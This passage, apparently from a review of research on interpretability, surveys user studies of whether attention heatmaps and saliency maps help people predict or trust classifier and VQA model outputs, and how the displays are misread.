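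The classifier was right 87% of the time, people agreed with 78.7% of its predictions, and they were right 72.5% of the time. These published figures imply that people followed about 79% of the classifier's correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. The heatmap therefore helped mainly by leading people to follow a classifier that was much better at the task than they were. With a poor classifier, the same effect would have made them less accurate.

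Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the same task to test real attention weights. They highlighted the ten words that received the most attention from BERT's first token in the last layer, averaged over heads. They compared these with LIME's highlights for BERT and with the words that had the largest coefficients in a linear classifier. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% versus 86.3%), but people did better with the linear classifier's explanations than with BERT's. LIME's highlights also helped them more than attention did.

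This comparison isn't quite fair to attention. The highlights from LIME and the linear classifier showed words that suggested a deceptive review in red and words that suggested a genuine one in green, but attention weights can't make that distinction. A review full of red words practically gives away the model's prediction, which is why Lai and Tan had left the distinction out of their earlier heatmaps. LIME's advantage may therefore come partly from revealing the prediction.

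The title refers to another difficulty. All the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invented a stay tended to name the city instead of specific places, so "Chicago" is a good sign of a fake review. Someone who doesn't know this would probably think a highlight on "Chicago" was a mistake. Short tutorials raised people's accuracy to about 60% without highlights during the test, still far below the models' accuracy.

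### Can people predict what the model will do?

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Some predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, and others predicted the answer itself. Each worker was given one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test.

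Feedback made workers much better at predicting the model. Those who found out after each practice photograph how the model had done later predicted whether it would be correct 75.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% for workers without feedback. They predicted its actual answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% without feedback. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to the question about rain, whatever the photograph showed, and that it was bad at counting people.

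The researchers tried explaining the model with its attention maps, bars showing its confidence, and maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that support an answer. None of these explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test with a transformer. Online workers saw a photograph and a question, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The attention map averaged all 12 heads in the last layer. The table shows how often people predicted correctly.

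| Display | All cases | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Map from one chosen head, plus error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Map trained to resemble human attention, plus error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary attention map made no difference. People were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted what they would have looked at themselves, but this similarity was a poor guide to whether the model was right. When Ray and colleagues compared the maps with human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected, the average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the map correctly highlighted a truck, but the model called the dump truck a pickup.

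The group with no map and the group with the ordinary map each gave at least 3,000 ratings. If those ratings were independent, a true benefit of more than about two percentage points would be unlikely. The null result is therefore fairly informative, at least for this kind of map.

Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict when the model would fail, and its error maps highlight the regions behind that prediction. With the error maps, people got better at predicting the model's wrong answers, although one group got worse at predicting its right ones. The paper reports a 30% improvement, but the averages in the table differ by only about three points. Both groups also saw a different attention map, so the error maps may not account for all of the improvement.

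*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) concludes much more than its experiment supports. Akula and Zhu divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them the predictions of VGG-16, a convolutional network that identified birds. Five of the groups also saw heatmaps from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. None of these methods displays attention weights, and VGG-16 has no attention layers.

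Akula and Zhu measured how well students could predict when the network would be right or wrong, which they call trust. The five heatmap groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it did detect a difference for two other kinds of explanation. One showed how much a concept, such as stripes, mattered to the network, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer.

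The students also found the heatmaps less useful, rating them between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with between 6.1 and 7.4 for the three alternatives. These results are evidence against heatmaps as a format, whatever numbers they display, but they can't show that attention weights in particular are uninformative.

### Showing what happens when part of the image disappears

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) showed 60 students a photograph and two partly covered versions of it, and asked which version a classifier would identify more confidently. Students with Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3 correct answers out of 10, and students with another kind of saliency map averaged 5.4, while guessing would give 5. The study also found a different display that clearly helped.

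A third group saw a graph that started from several small parts of the photograph, each enough for the classifier to recognise the object. Links led from each part to versions with one more patch removed, and the graph showed the classifier's confidence for every version. These students got 8.6 questions right. They were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whereas students with saliency maps were about equally confident in both.

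The graph had an obvious advantage, because the questions were about covering parts of the image and the graph contained the results of doing that. But this is also a good reason to use such graphs. A single map gives each region one number, so it can't show that either of two regions would be enough on its own, or that one matters only when another is missing. The graphs took longer to read, but Shitole and colleagues considered the extra time worthwhile.

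### Do people read the colours correctly?

People may also misread a heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences each, with the words coloured at random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was the only information about importance, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

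Several other things affected the ratings, including word length, sentence length and how many sentences the worker had already seen. Short words got lower ratings, perhaps because they have a smaller coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found effects of word length and capitalization, this time with Wikipedia sentences and for both random and real scores. A reader of an attention heatmap might therefore underestimate a large weight on "not" and overestimate the same weight on "disappointing".

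When Schuff and colleagues used bars instead of colours, word length no longer affected how accurately people read the scores. But bars were the format that experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study liked least. These findings are compatible, because people can read a display accurately without finding it helpful. They are a reason not to choose a display by asking users which one they prefer.

Similar problems arise with images. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted the objects in photographs. The answers depended on whether the map appeared as a heatmap, contour lines or a mask that showed or hid each pixel. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little.

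Changing a heatmap's colours may not be enough to help people understand a model. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), Labarta, Hoang and colleagues tested heatmaps for an image classifier on 455 people, using three colour scales. Average accuracy was 51.4%, but participants reported 73% confidence. They gave the positive answer in 69.6% of cases where it was correct and 66.8% where it was wrong, so they could hardly distinguish correct positive answers from wrong ones. Visually impaired participants were less confident than the others, and a colour scale designed for accessibility sometimes widened this gap.

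### Are the weights, the display or the task at fault?

A null result doesn't show why a heatmap failed to help. In Ray and colleagues' experiment, part of the problem was that the averaged attention weights matched human attention about equally well whether the model was right or wrong. But when the researchers searched the individual heads, they found one whose correlation with human attention was 0.35 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones, a small but statistically significant difference that averaging had hidden. No group saw this head's map without an error map, so we don't know whether people could have used it on its own.

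In other cases, the map may contain information that people miss. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained two small networks to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The network given the question and the image was right 65% of the time, while the one given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73.1% of the time. Workers who saw the same kind of map did not benefit from it. The networks learned from far more examples than the 50 that each worker practised on, so longer training might have helped people too.

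The task can also require information that a heatmap doesn't show, such as whether the model will take the truck for a pickup or a dump truck. Predicting correctness is therefore a hard test for a heatmap, which shows where a model reads from. But it is a reasonable test of the common assumption that a sensible map means a reliable answer, and that assumption failed.

Positive results need just as much care, because Carvallo and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Ray and colleagues, and Akula and Zhu all compared heatmaps with no heatmap, but none had a group that saw random ones. This matters because in Lai and Tan's results, part of the increase in trust came from having any highlights at all. Even random highlights may be too weak a control for images. Ray and colleagues calculated a helpfulness score from how much better a map matched human attention when the model was right than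 when it was wrong. A blob in the middle of every photograph scored 2.35, compared with 0.4 for the model's real attention map. The blob contains no information about the model, but it can still help people guess whether the model is right, because the model tends to do better when the important objects are in the middle.

These experiments also don't test debugging, one of the main uses of attention heatmaps. Lai and colleagues distinguish between models that imitate what people can already do and models that find patterns people don't know. With the first kind, such as a classifier of film reviews, people can learn little about the task from highlights, but developers could use them to find a fault in the model. A developer can look at hundreds of examples and test a suspicion with an experiment, whereas most participants in these experiments made a quick judgement about one example at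 a time.

A fair test of whether attention heatmaps help with debugging would use models with a known fault, such as an occupation classifier that relies on "she" and "he". Some developers would get the real attention weights, some would get shuffled ones, and others would get only the model's predictions. The researchers would measure how many developers found the fault, how long they took, and how often they reported faults that weren't there.
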